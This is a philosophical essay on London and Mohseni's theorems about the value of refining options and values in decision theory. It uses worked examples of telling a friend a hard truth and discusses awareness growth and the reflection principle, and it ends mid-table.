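London and Mohseni describe a decision problem by the propositions the agent considers, its list of possible acts, its credences and its utilities. They imagine an unbounded agent that has considered every proposition and evaluated its acts in the finest detail it can control. Real agents are bounded and have considered only some of these propositions, so their lists contain coarse acts such as Tell, each of which covers several finer ones.

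A *binary refinement* splits one act A into two, A-and-B₁ and A-and-B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are propositions the agent had not considered before and exactly one of them is true if the agent does A. The two new acts replace A on the agent's list of acts, and the others stay the same. For example, if B₁ is telling kindly and B₂ is telling harshly, the list {Tell, Silent} becomes {Tell kindly, Tell harshly, Silent}. To distinguish three ways of telling, an agent can split Tell and then split one of the results, so London and Mohseni prove their results only for splits into two.

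Discovering a new act fits the same pattern if the agent's list includes a catch-all, such as "do something else". An agent that realises it could write its friend a letter has split the catch-all into writing a letter and doing anything else. However, this requires the agent to put a utility on "something else" before it knows what that might be.

### What the agent expects to find

An agent can't know what a refinement will show before making it, but it can have expectations. London and Mohseni represent these expectations as a probability distribution over possible results. Each result assigns each part a utility (u₁ and u₂) and a credence (p₁ and p₂).

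Thinking about how to tell the truth may also change how likely the agent is to tell it at all. Suppose its credence in telling was 0.5, and it now has credences of 0.4 in telling kindly and 0.2 in telling harshly. With its credence of 0.5 in staying silent, the three add up to 1.1, so the agent divides each by 1.1. The only restriction is that the agent does not expect to find telling impossible or certain.

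Rescaling doesn't change the ratio q = p₁/(p₁ + p₂), which is the probability of B₁ if the agent does A. Here q is two thirds. After the refinement, Jeffrey's formula gives A as a whole the value q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂.

The theorem has two main conditions. The *refinement reflection principle* requires an act's present utility to equal the utility the agent expects to give it after refinement. If E[…] is the average over all the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, then

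U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

An agent that rates Tell at 5 but expects to rate it at 6 after some thought violates the principle and should apparently raise its rating now. The agent may still expect its rating to change, as long as the possible rises and falls balance out. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires following the principle.

The second condition, *refinement uncertainty*, is that the agent assigns positive probability to the two parts differing in utility. The proof also requires both parts to keep a positive probability, so q is neither 0 nor 1.

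### The theorem and its proof

Let A be the agent's best act at present and V₀ its utility. Let V₁ be the utility of the agent's best act after it has refined A. London and Mohseni's Theorem 4 is that if both conditions hold for A, then

E[V₁] > V₀.

The proof rests on the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers exceeds any weighted average of them, provided both weights are positive. If u₁ is larger than u₂, it exceeds the average by

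u₁ − [q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂] = (1 − q)(u₁ − u₂),

which is positive because both factors are. The theorem then follows in four steps:

1. After the refinement, the agent can choose either part of A, so V₁ is at least as large as the larger of u₁ and u₂.
2. The larger of u₁ and u₂ is never below their weighted average, and it is above it whenever they differ.
3. By refinement uncertainty, they differ with positive probability. So the expected value of the larger one is strictly above the expected value of the average.
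4. By the refinement reflection principle, the expected value of the average is U₀(A), which is V₀.

London and Mohseni compare the coarse act to a bundle of goods that someone buys without looking inside. That buyer gets the average of what such bundles contain, whereas a buyer who can open the bundle takes the best item.

The gain is an average over possible results, and a particular refinement can still show that the agent's best act is worth less than it had thought. Suppose Tell is the agent's only option and is worth 5. Thinking about it will show either that its two versions are worth 7 and 6 or that they are worth 4 and 3. All these possibilities are equally likely. The agent will choose the better version and get 7 or 4, which averages 5.5. Even if it gets 4, refining has not made it worse off, because by its new estimate, telling without any thought would have been worth only 3.5.

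The proof assumes nothing about the agent's other acts, but they can add to the gain by giving the agent something to fall back on. If the agent could also stay silent, for 5 points, it would end up with 7 or 5, an average of 6.

The theorem covers only the refinement of the agent's best act. Refining a worse act can't lower the expected value as long as the best act keeps its value, but it may not raise it either. At an honesty weight of 0.3, Tell is worth 3.8 and Silent 5.8. If Tell splits into versions with kindness scores of 4 and 0, they are worth 5.2 and 2.4, so the agent still chooses Silent.

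### What refining is worth in the example

Suppose the agent gives honesty and kindness equal weight and considers thinking harder about how it might tell its friend. It thinks there is an even chance that this will show a difference between telling kindly and telling harshly. If there is a difference, both versions score 8 for honesty, but the kind version scores 8 for kindness and the harsh one scores −4. Otherwise, both score 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, as Tell did before. The agent thinks that if it tells its friend, it is equally likely to do so kindly or harshly, so q is 0.5.

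| What the agent finds | Probability | Tell kindly | Tell harshly | Silent | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A difference | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| No difference | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Tell as a whole is worth 5 in both rows, so the refinement reflection principle holds. Before refining, the agent's best act is worth 5. After refining, it expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so the refinement is worth 1.5 points.

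This gain depends on the weights. Telling kindly is worth 8 at any weight, because it scores 8 on both values, so the refinement is worth half the difference between 8 and the value of the agent's current best act. That is 1.1 points if honesty has a weight of 0.3 and 0.9 points if it has a weight of 0.7. If only honesty counts, the gain is zero, because the two versions of Tell are equally honest, so the agent values them equally and has no refinement uncertainty.

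The case of 0.3 also shows that an agent should not always refine its best act first. Silent is the best act in that case. Suppose the agent could split it into two equally likely versions, with kindness scores of 7.5 and 6.5. The better version is worth 6.15, a gain of 0.35. The agent would do better to refine Tell, even though it is the worse act, because refining it would reveal more.

Now suppose the agent is unsure of the weight and has equal credence in 0.3 and 0.7. It could learn the right weight, refine Tell, or do both.

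| | Weight not learned | Weight learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tell not refined | 5 | 6 |
| Tell refined | 6.5 | 7 |

Refining alone is worth 1.5 points and learning the weight alone is worth 1, but doing both is worth only 2. The two inquiries partly substitute for each other, as learning what honesty requires and learning its weight did. Once the agent has refined Tell, it should expect learning the weight to add only half a point, because the weight no longer matters if the agent has found a kind way to tell its friend.

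### Why utility is the right measure

London and Mohseni at one point define the value of an act as its probability multiplied by its utility, and use this to express the expected gain from refining. The theorem itself correctly compares acts by utility alone. Multiplying by probability penalizes an act just because the agent is unlikely to perform it.

Suppose the agent's credence in Tell is 0.5, and a refinement distinguishes telling kindly from telling harshly without changing that credence. Each version then has a probability of 0.25. If each act is scored by multiplying its probability by its value, telling kindly scores 0.25 × 8 = 2 and staying silent scores 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the agent would stay silent even though telling kindly is worth 3 points more. The highest score is also 2.5 before and after the refinement, whatever its result, so the agent would seem to gain nothing by refining.

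The product is useful for proofs in Bolker's mathematics because it adds up, but it is not a guide to choosing. For example, Tell's product of 2.5 is the sum of 2 for telling kindly and 0.5 for telling harshly, whereas Tell's utility is an average of their utilities.

### How the agent would have acted anyway

The number q is a credence about what the agent itself will do, and Levi rejected such credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports his objection that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation. It also reports the replies of James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. Levi's objection is slightly awkward for London and Mohseni, who draw on his work elsewhere.

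In the case of the friend, q can fairly naturally be read as a forecast of how the agent would tell the truth if it went ahead without thinking about how. The gain from refining depends heavily on this forecast. Suppose that, if there is a difference to find, the agent would be kind nine times in ten without reflecting. Tell is then worth 7.4 if there is a difference and 5 if there isn't, which averages 6.2. Refining still yields 6.5, a gain of only 0.3 points.

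Many people decide to tell a friend something painful and then work out how to say it on the way there. If the theorem assumes they leave how they say it to chance, it overstates what they gain by refining before choosing. They may still gain something, because someone who pictures only an average conversation may decide not to have it.

In ethics, Portmore (2016) asks a similar question in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*: is baking a pie permissible because baking some particular kind of pie is, is it the other way round, or is neither fact more basic? One can ask the same about an act's worth. An agent that rated a coarse act by its best version would value Tell at 8 if there is a difference and 5 if there isn't. It would start at 6.5, and refining would add nothing. This agent would violate Jeffrey's formula, which averages over versions. Whether this is a mistake seems to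 depend on whether the agent will find the best version when it acts.

The theorem also requires the agent to be able to choose between the parts. A split counts as a refinement of the agent's options only if both parts are things it can do. Suppose the agent splits Tell into "I tell my friend and she forgives me" and "I tell my friend and she doesn't". The distinction matters, but the agent can't choose to be forgiven, so the value of Tell is still the average of the two parts' values, and the first step of the proof fails. This requirement is easy to overlook in Jeffrey's framework, where acts and other facts are all propositions.

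### When to stop refining

London and Mohseni derive as a corollary that each further refinement raises the expected value again. An agent that met the conditions every time should therefore never stop refining if doing so took no time or effort. But thinking takes both, and Bradley describes a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the efficiency of reaching it. A description with too few features may leave out something the choice depends on, and one with too many takes more effort than the decision justifies. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should consider the chance of rain and ignore dust storms on Mars.

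London and Mohseni's Theorem 7 gives a stopping rule for the case where every refinement costs the same amount, c. Let Δ₀ be the expected gain from the first refinement, Δ₁ the expected further gain from the second, and so on. They assume *vanishing returns*, meaning that each expected gain is smaller than the one before and the gains shrink towards zero. The agent should then keep refining until the next expected gain is less than c.

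Suppose the first refinement is worth 1.5 points, and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. If the agent gives up 0.5 points for each refinement, it should refine twice. The first two refinements bring 2.25 points in exchange for 1, and the third would bring only 0.375. If the agent gives up 2 points for each refinement, it should not refine at all.

The rule is simple because the agent only has to look one step ahead. If the next refinement isn't worth making, then under vanishing returns no later one is either. London and Mohseni think early distinctions will usually resolve the largest uncertainties. This is plausible if the agent can tell which distinctions are promising and start with those.

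The assumption rules out cases where a minor distinction leads to an important one. Suppose the agent first splits Tell into telling in person and telling by letter, for an expected gain of only 0.1. It could then split telling in person into a kind and a harsh version, for an expected gain of 1.5. If each refinement costs 0.5, the two together bring 1.6 points for a cost of 1, but an agent that looked only one step ahead would never make the first. Inquiry often seems to work like this, since people may have to try several unhelpful ways of looking at a problem before they find a good one.

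The expected gains also depend on what the agent has already found. If it has found a kind way to tell its friend, worth 8 points, there may be little left to improve. If it has found no difference, its best act is still worth 5, and another distinction could be worth looking for. So it has to re-estimate the next gain after each result instead of working through a list it drew up at the start.

### An act that is best on every value

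In half the cases in the example, refining Tell reveals an act that is best no matter how much weight honesty gets. London and Mohseni's Theorem 9 is about such cases. An act *multi-value dominates* the others if it is at least as good as each of them on every value and better on at least one. Even an agent that thinks it wrong to weigh its values against each other can choose such an act.

The theorem starts from a dilemma in which one value favours A and another favours not doing A. The agent refines A, and the refinement reflection principle holds for each value separately. The agent's uncertainty about how the two parts of A will score on one value is independent of its uncertainty about how they will score on the other. If one part of A multi-value dominates every other act in some of the results the agent considers possible, the refinement has a positive probability of removing the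 dilemma.

The proof starts with a possible result in which one part is strictly better than everything else on both values. That part will still be better if all the scores change by a small enough amount, so the same is true throughout a region around that result. The region has positive probability because the result is possible.

This is a much weaker guarantee than Theorem 4. The agent has to assume that a dominating act might turn up, and the theorem adds only that the probability of finding one is above zero, which could be as low as one in a million.

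A simple distribution shows roughly how large the probability might be. Suppose refining Tell will produce two versions, which the agent is equally likely to carry out. One scores 8 + h for honesty and 2 + k for kindness, and the other scores 8 − h and 2 − k. The agent thinks h and k are independent, with h equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 4 and k anywhere from −10 to 10. The versions average 8 and 2, as the reflection principle requires. Silent still scores 3 and 7.

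For one version to be best on both values, two things have to happen:

- The more honest version must also be the kinder one. This happens if h and k have the same sign, which has a probability of one half.
- The kinder version must be kinder than Silent. This happens if k is more than 5 or less than −5, which also has a probability of one half.

Neither version can score below 4 for honesty, so both are always more honest than Silent. The two requirements are independent, so the probability that the refinement removes the dilemma is one quarter.

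In another quarter of cases, the kinder version beats Silent on both values, but the other version is even more honest. The agent then knows it should tell its friend, but still needs to weight the two values to decide how. In the remaining half, Silent is still the kindest act and the original conflict persists.

Refining is still well worth it in this case, because at equal weights it raises the expected value of the agent's best act from 5 to about 7.6. An agent that can't or won't weigh its values can't rely on such a figure, only on the one-in-four chance of escaping its dilemma.

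An agent that has already narrowed down its weights has a better chance, because it only needs an act that is best at every weight it still permits. If it permits only honesty weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability of finding such an act is about 64% under the same distribution. More values make full dominance less likely. With three independent values instead of two, the probability that the same version is better on all of them falls from one half to one quarter, and it halves again with each further value.

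Independence is also a generous assumption for honesty and kindness, because people often make a hard truth gentler by leaving some of it out. If every gain in kindness costs some honesty, no version of Tell can be better than another on both values, and the condition of Theorem 9 fails. The agent may then find that its kindest way of telling the truth is really a Hint, which is still less kind than Silent.

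## Whether refinement is more than preference learning

An agent that finds a kinder way to tell its friend the truth has learned something, but so has an agent that discovers its own preferences, and Good's theorem already covers preference learning. Option refinement might be a new kind of inquiry or the same preference learning in a different notation.

London and Mohseni think it is new. They deny that refining values collapses into refining beliefs, and they appeal to results about two agents to support this. For a single agent, the case has to rest on an argument like this one:

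1. In preference learning, the agent starts with a list of candidate utility functions and has a credence in each.
2. Updating by Bayes' theorem only moves credence around within that list.
3. An agent that refines an act splits it by a distinction it had not considered before.
4. An agent has no credences or utilities for anything that depends on a distinction it has not considered.
5. So an agent that refines an act is not updating on its list.

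The first two premises describe how the standard models work, though a few systems, such as robots that learn new features from people, are exceptions. The third is part of London and Mohseni's definition. The fourth is the weak point, because an agent that has never thought of telling its friend kindly can still have expectations about what it would find if it thought further. London and Mohseni's own theorem requires the agent to have such expectations.

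### A prior over the results of refining

A defender of preference learning can treat the utilities that the two parts of an act might turn out to have as the unknown parameter. Suppose the agent's list has always included two placeholder acts, "the first version of telling" and "the second version of telling". As before, there is an even chance that the versions differ. If they do, one is worth 8 and the other 2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If they don't, both are worth 5. Each placeholder then has an expected worth of

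0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.

If the agent learns the utilities before choosing, it can pick the better version, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. The gain is 1.5 points, the same as from refining, and Good's theorem accounts for it. So when the agent has no reason to expect either version to be better, the arithmetic of Theorem 4 is a special case of Good's.

But nobody can carry out "the first version of telling" without knowing what it is. Suppose we replace this placeholder with the act's real name, "tell kindly". The agent thinks telling kindly is equally likely to be worth 8 or 5, so it expects 6.5 from the act, which it can do straight away. Finding out whether the manner of telling makes a difference is now worth nothing, because telling kindly is never the worse version. The whole 1.5 points came from having thought of the act, not from learning exactly what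 it was worth.

The agent did have a suitable act all along, namely "think of a gentler way and then use it", but an agent that does this is refining first and choosing second. The prior explains why an agent can expect to gain from thinking before it knows what it will think of, but doesn't supply the gentler way.

### Leaving room for what one has not thought of

Another way to defend the reduction is to give the agent a catch-all proposition that covers everything it has not considered. Many philosophers distrust catch-alls because it is hard to assign a probability to a proposition whose content one can't spell out.

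De Canson gives the best defence in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Her examples show that catch-alls, such as "some other theory", are sometimes easier to assess than ordinary propositions. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book, thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think it is probably something else. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed may likewise be confident that the right theory is one nobody has formulated yet. And a layperson told that the two leading theories are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither of them any better than "some other theory".

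De Canson points out that Bayesians can't avoid catch-all propositions like "something else". Anyone who considers that it might rain also has to consider that it might not, and "not a novel and not poems" has the same logical form. On her view, all awareness growth is refinement. The recipient who comes to think of short stories, for example, splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again".

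*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) presents a related result about an agent that samples objects one after another and has beliefs about whether the next will be new or already familiar. The agent can expect something new without being able to describe it.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, are more cautious. They doubt that anyone can grasp a proposition that covers *all* the other ways the world might be, but they accept a *subjective* catch-all for whatever the agent suspects it has left out. Their example is a policymaker considering solar radiation management (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). She prefers to go ahead in every contingency she can name, yet she abstains because of what she might have missed. Suppose, for illustration, that going ahead is 2 points better in all of those contingencies and that she has a credence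 of 0.1 in the catch-all. If she still abstains, she must expect going ahead to be at least 18 points worse in the catch-all case. So an agent can assign a utility to the unforeseen as well as a probability.

These arguments largely defeat the fourth premise, but they don't show that awareness growth is ordinary updating. An agent conditionalises on a proposition it already has, and the book's recipient had no proposition about short stories. A catch-all reserves some credence for possibilities she hasn't thought of, but it doesn't determine how she should divide that credence between short stories and the rest.

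Although the policymaker can weigh an outcome she can't describe, she can't perform an act without being able to describe it. Awareness growth is therefore more than updating, even for an agent that has a sensible credence and utility for everything it has missed. Unawareness of options is the main issue for option refinement. Steele and Stefánsson mostly set it aside, though they think their model could probably handle it.

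An agent that doesn't suspect it has missed anything has no subjective catch-all. It also gives no positive probability to finding a difference between the versions of an act, so London and Mohseni's theorem doesn't help it, and it sees no reason to look.

### What to believe after noticing a new possibility

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone wondering what film her local cinema is showing tonight. She has considered French and German films, and thrillers and comedies. If she then realizes that the language may be easy or hard, she splits the possibilities she already had, which is *refinement*. If she realizes that the film may be a drama, she adds a possibility, which is *expansion*.

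In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both cases, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B are incompatible basic possibilities that the agent had already considered, then

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P is the agent's credence before its awareness grows and P⁺ its credence afterwards. If she thought a German film twice as likely as a French one, she should still think so after remembering dramas. Richard Bradley, whose work on Savage's theory came up earlier, defends essentially the same rule as a form of conservatism. The agent should keep its relative beliefs about the old possibilities when all that has happened is that it noticed a new one.

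There are convincing counterexamples to the rule, sensible as it looks. In one example from Steele and Stefánsson, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he had not considered. This lowers the probability he gives to an affair relative to the two just being warm friends, which seems perfectly rational.

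Pettigrew gives a second counterexample in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* Someone with no relevant information gives a credence of one third each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. She still doesn't know how common each position is, so she gives each of the four a credence of one quarter. She used to think Jan was as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, and now she thinks Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal. It is hard to call her irrational, though not everyone will accept that she should count positions this way.

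One can try to save the rule by dividing the change into two steps. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises reverse Bayesianism by adding a step of ordinary conditioning, and the original rule is the special case in which that step does nothing. Steele and Stefánsson think the second step is artificial, since after the man hears about the party, nothing further happens for him to condition on. But the friend's suggestion could itself be evidence. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), Halpern and Piermont, who offer a rival to reverse Bayesianism, note that telling someone something can both inform them and expand their awareness. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos separates revising what an agent is aware of from extending its beliefs, and argues that philosophers need a theory of the first before they can state a rule for the second.

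Pettigrew's broader result suggests that there may be no strong rule for responding to awareness growth. He takes six arguments that all support conditionalisation when an agent gets new evidence, and finds that they disagree when applied to awareness growth. Depending on the argument, the agent's old credences place no constraint on its new ones, a fairly modest constraint, or one that Pettigrew finds implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth much less than responses to evidence.

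London and Mohseni don't need reverse Bayesianism. In the earlier rescaling example, the agent's credences in telling and staying silent moved from 0.5 each to 6/11 and 5/11. Their ratio rose from 1 to 1.2, which violates reverse Bayesianism. The model allows this as long as the agent could not have predicted the direction of the change, so the counterexamples don't undermine Theorem 4.

The research on awareness growth is mostly about credences, though, and Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take an agent's basic values as given. So it doesn't establish that refining one's values is worthwhile.

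### What awareness is worth

The economist John Quiggin defined a value of awareness in 2016, by analogy with the value of information. Spyros Galanis showed in 2015 that unawareness can make an agent process information wrongly, so that more information can be worth less to it.

Greater awareness can also do harm. Suppose Tell is worth 6 and Silent 5, and it then occurs to the agent that if it tells, its friend might never speak to it again, which would be worth −10. If the right credence in this is 0.02, Tell is still worth 5.68. But an alarmed agent might put it at 0.2. Tell would then seem to be worth only 2.8, and the agent would stay silent, which is 0.68 worse than telling at the right credence.

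Theorem 4 doesn't rule out such mistakes. It guarantees a gain only by the agent's own expectations, so an agent that tends to panic about new possibilities may expect to gain from refining but lose on average. An outside observer with better information could measure the loss, but the agent couldn't foresee it without first correcting its expectations.

### The thing that gets split is an act

A more serious objection to London and Mohseni is that their theorem is about options, not values. In their model, the bounded agent has only the part of the unbounded agent's ranking that covers the propositions it has considered. When it refines an act, it uncovers more of that ranking without changing any of it.

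Taken strictly, this would mean that the agent's score for Tell is already exactly right, since Tell's true utility is the average over its versions. The theorem is more general because it allows the score to turn out too high or too low. On either reading, the agent is learning about a fixed utility function, which is also how preference learning describes it.

The hard-truth example supports this. When the agent discovers that it can tell its friend the truth kindly, it cares about honesty and kindness as much as before, but it has found an act that does well on both. One could describe this as an agent with settled values finding a better option.

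The strict gain depends on the agent being able to choose that option, as it can't when the parts differ in whether its friend forgives it. Let U₁(Tell) be the value of Tell as a whole after refining. If Tell was the agent's best act to begin with and it can't control which part occurs, the most one can prove is

E[V₁] ≥ E[U₁(Tell)] = U₀(Tell) = V₀.

The first step holds because telling is still available. The second step is the refinement reflection principle. The strict inequality no longer follows, because it came from picking the better part. The agent now gains only if some result would make it switch acts, as in Good's theorem.

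The earlier case shows the difference. In it, the two versions of Tell turn out to be worth either 7 and 6 or 4 and 3. Suppose the two versions are equally likely if the agent tells. Tell as a whole then turns out to be worth either 6.5 or 3.5.

| Acts available at the start | Gain if the agent controls the version | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tell, or Silent at 5 | 1 | 0.75 |

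An agent without control still benefits if it can fall back on Silent when the news about Tell is bad, but it gains nothing if it has no alternative to Tell.

Control can also be partial. People often mean to be gentle but sound cold. In the main example, a kind version is worth 8 and a harsh one 2 if there is a difference. If the agent manages the kind version with probability r when it tries, trying is worth 2 + 6r if there is a difference and 5 if there isn't, so refining gains 3r − 1.5 points. An agent that always succeeds gains the full 1.5, one that succeeds three times in four gains 0.75, and one that does no better than chance gains nothing. For someone who is bad at delivering hard news, practising may be worth more than further reflection.

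### Three gains side by side

In all three inquiries worked out so far, Tell and Silent start at 5 points each. The last column shows what each inquiry would be worth if the agent had already promised to tell its friend, so that Silent was no longer available.

| What the agent finds out | Gain | Needs a new option? | Needs a possible switch between Tell and Silent? | Gain if it has to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
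| Whether honesty has a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 | 1 | No | Yes | 0 |
| What honesty requires | 1.25 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Whether there is a kinder way to tell | 1.5 | Yes | No | 1.5 |

The other columns matter more than the sizes of the gains, which depend on scores chosen for the example. Learning the weight and learning what honesty requires are both cases of Good's theorem, and neither has any value to an agent whose choice is already fixed. Finding a kinder way to tell can have value even then, though the agent does still choose a manner of telling that it would otherwise have left to chance.

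These guarantees are slightly awkward for London and Mohseni. Learning what honesty requires is the inquiry in the table that most clearly concerns the content of a value, but it has only the weak guarantee that it won't make things worse in expectation, while the strict guarantee applies to the inquiry that can leave every value unchanged.

### Does the agent's value change?

When London and Mohseni contrast their view with Levi's, they write that "inquiry can result in an alteration to a value". Shortly afterwards, they instead explain their results by saying that an agent can specify more precisely the commitments it already endorses. The second description is much closer to the model, since nothing in Theorem 4 represents an agent that gives up honesty for loyalty.

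The best defence of the stronger wording starts from Jeffrey's theory, in which every proposition the agent considers has a utility. An agent that distinguishes telling kindly from telling harshly must assign each a utility, so the utility function it acts on has changed. Where Tell once had a single kindness score of 2, telling kindly now scores 8 and telling harshly −4. London and Mohseni also recommend treating one's current utilities as provisional hypotheses, and an agent that does so may not care much whether it has changed a value or understood it better.

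This works if the agent has learned something about kindness, for instance that it depends on how one says a thing as well as on what one says. We can test for that by looking at the agent's other decisions. An agent that has changed its idea of kindness should also judge differently how a doctor gives a patient bad news, whereas one that has merely thought of gentler words for this conversation has no reason to. London and Mohseni's model represents both agents the same way, by adding two acts with two utilities. So the theorem is compatible with the agent having specified a value, but it doesn't show that the gain came from doing so.

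### When different properties come to matter

In *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List present a model of preference change that needs neither new options nor an unknown parameter. Each option has a set of properties, and only some properties motivate the agent at any given time. The agent compares two options by the motivating properties each one has, using a *weighing relation* that ranks sets of properties. The motivating properties can change over time while the weighing relation stays fixed.

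Suppose an agent's weighing relation ranks being both truthful and gentle first, only truthful second, only gentle third, and neither last. Telling kindly is both truthful and gentle, telling harshly is only truthful, and staying silent is only gentle.

| Properties that motivate the agent | Its ranking |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Tell kindly and tell harshly tie, ahead of Silent |
| Gentleness | Tell kindly and Silent tie, ahead of tell harshly |
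| Both | Tell kindly, then tell harshly, then Silent |

An agent that cares only about gentleness prefers silence to a harsh truth. If it comes to care about truthfulness too, it prefers the harsh truth. Its three options and its weighing relation stay the same. It also need not have become aware of anything new, since it may have known all along that silence was less truthful but not cared.

Dietrich and List prove that a fixed weighing relation can't explain every change of preference. Given a mild assumption about which sets of properties can motivate the agent, a fixed relation exists exactly when two conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, if further properties start to matter and neither of two options has any of them, the agent ranks those two options as it did before. If coming to care about loyalty reverses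 an agent's ranking of two acts that have nothing to do with loyalty, no fixed weighing relation over these properties fits that agent.

Such an agent's values have changed if we count the properties that motivate it as its values, but not if we count the weighing relation. The same ambiguity affects London and Mohseni's agent, whose working utility function changes while the complete one behind it does not. Dietrich and List's model separates the two parts more clearly, but it has no counterpart to Theorem 4. A property can start to matter to someone because she has thought carefully or because she has seen an advertisement, and the model treats both cases the same way. To calculate an expected gain, one would have to add credences about which properties will come to matter and a standard for judging the resulting choices.

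## Whether present values should match expected later ones

London and Mohseni assume a standard for judging later choices. They measure the gain from refining by the utilities the agent will have afterwards, and the refinement reflection principle requires those later utilities to match the agent's present ones on average. This extends a principle about belief to values, and most philosophers find the belief principle implausible in its general form.

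### From beliefs to preferences

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the original principle in 1984. Let P be an agent's present credences and P_new its credences at some later time. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* states it, if the agent thinks that P_new(H) might equal r, then

P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r.

The agent should now be 70% confident of rain on the supposition that tomorrow it will be 70% confident of rain. Its present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences it might later have. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future selves as experts.

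An agent that changes its mind only by Bayesian updating obeys the principle automatically. The same holds for the worth of an act when the agent is learning which of several candidate utility functions θ is right:

Σ_e P(e) · Σ_θ P(θ | e) · u(A, θ) = Σ_θ P(θ) · u(A, θ).

When the agent consulted a sensible relative about honesty, its expected weight had equal chances of becoming 0.6 or 0.4, which average to the 0.5 it started with. In preference learning, reflection therefore follows without a separate assumption. An agent that refines its options has no complete list of candidates to average over, so London and Mohseni have to assume reflection.

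Steele and Stefánsson had already extended reflection to awareness growth in two principles. As London and Mohseni summarise them, an agent's credence should equal the credence it expects to have once its awareness has grown, and a rational agent should not expect its preference ranking to change. London and Mohseni say their own principle satisfies both. Whether it satisfies the second depends on what "expect" means. Suppose Tell is worth 5 and Silent 4.9, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it will come to rate Tell at 4.5 and a 10% chance that it will come to rate it at 9.5. The average is still 5, but the agent is 90% sure that it will end up ranking Silent above Tell. This seems rational, so the second principle should probably concern the average of the agent's possible later values rather than its most likely later ranking.

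### Why an agent might raise its rating now

If an agent trusts its own thinking and expects that further thought will lead it to rate an act more highly, it has a reason to raise its rating now, because otherwise it is ignoring something it already knows.

Van Fraassen's own argument used a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain and is certain that its credence will be 0.7 tomorrow. Today it will accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Tomorrow it will buy the ticket back for 70 cents, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

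One can build a similar case for values. Suppose the agent has arranged to meet its friend and tell the truth. It rates telling the truth at 5 and staying silent at 5.5, so it gives up 0.4 points to cancel the meeting. After some thought it rates telling the truth at 6, as it knew it would, and gives up another 0.4 points to arrange the meeting again. It now has the same arrangement it started with, but has lost 0.8 points.

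These losses show that the present and later ratings conflict, but not which of them is wrong. An agent that knows it will be drunk tomorrow could lose money in the same way, and it would do better to avoid the bookmaker tomorrow than to adopt its drunk opinions today.

### Later selves that are not experts

Counterexamples to reflection about belief mostly have this form. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* describes one kind, in which an agent knows that misleading evidence will produce its future credences. Fatigue provides a parallel for values. Someone who will be thinking about her friend at midnight, after a bad day, may know that every way of telling the truth will look hopeless by then, but she has no reason to think so at breakfast.

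Briggs points out that the same type of Dutch book argument supports both reflection and conditionalisation. If the counterexamples show that it proves too much about reflection, it may not be a good defence of conditionalisation either. This also matters to advocates of free evidence, because Good's theorem assumes an agent that expects to conditionalise.

*Diachronic Dutch Books* discusses Briggs's answer, which distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. An agent that fails to conditionalise is incoherent over time, but one that violates reflection because it suspects it might fail to conditionalise may only be doubting itself, and the doubt may be justified. A qualified version of the reflection principle therefore binds an agent only if it is certain that it will conditionalise on true evidence.

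London and Mohseni refer readers to critical work by the philosopher Kevin Dorst. Zollman and Dorst (2025), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine agents that are not *introspective*, meaning that they are uncertain of their own credences. If such agents are known to act reliably on their credences, coherent failures of reflection are at best short-lived; otherwise, the failures can last and may even be rational. An agent that is unsure what it values may also be unsure how highly it now rates an act, and so can't easily check whether its present rating matches its expected later rating.

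Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) limits van Fraassen's principle to learning and other favourable changes, and adds a similar backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. For the tired agent, this would mean deferring at midnight to what it thought at breakfast. This seems right, but changes in values are harder to sort into favourable and unfavourable than changes in beliefs. More evidence normally improves an agent's beliefs, but whether growing more tolerant of white lies is an improvement depends on how much honesty matters, which is what the agent wanted to find out.

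### What a predictable bias costs

Suppose honesty has a settled weight of 0.7, so that Tell is worth 6.2 and Silent 4.2. Thinking has an even chance of revealing a kind version of Tell worth 8 and a harsh one worth 4.4. If it doesn't, both versions are worth 6.2. But picturing the conversation also fills the agent with dread, which lowers its later rating of every version of telling by the same amount. The agent foresees this, and by its present values the dread is no reason to keep quiet.

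| Drop in its ratings of telling | If there is a kinder version | If there isn't | Expected worth by present values | Gain from refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
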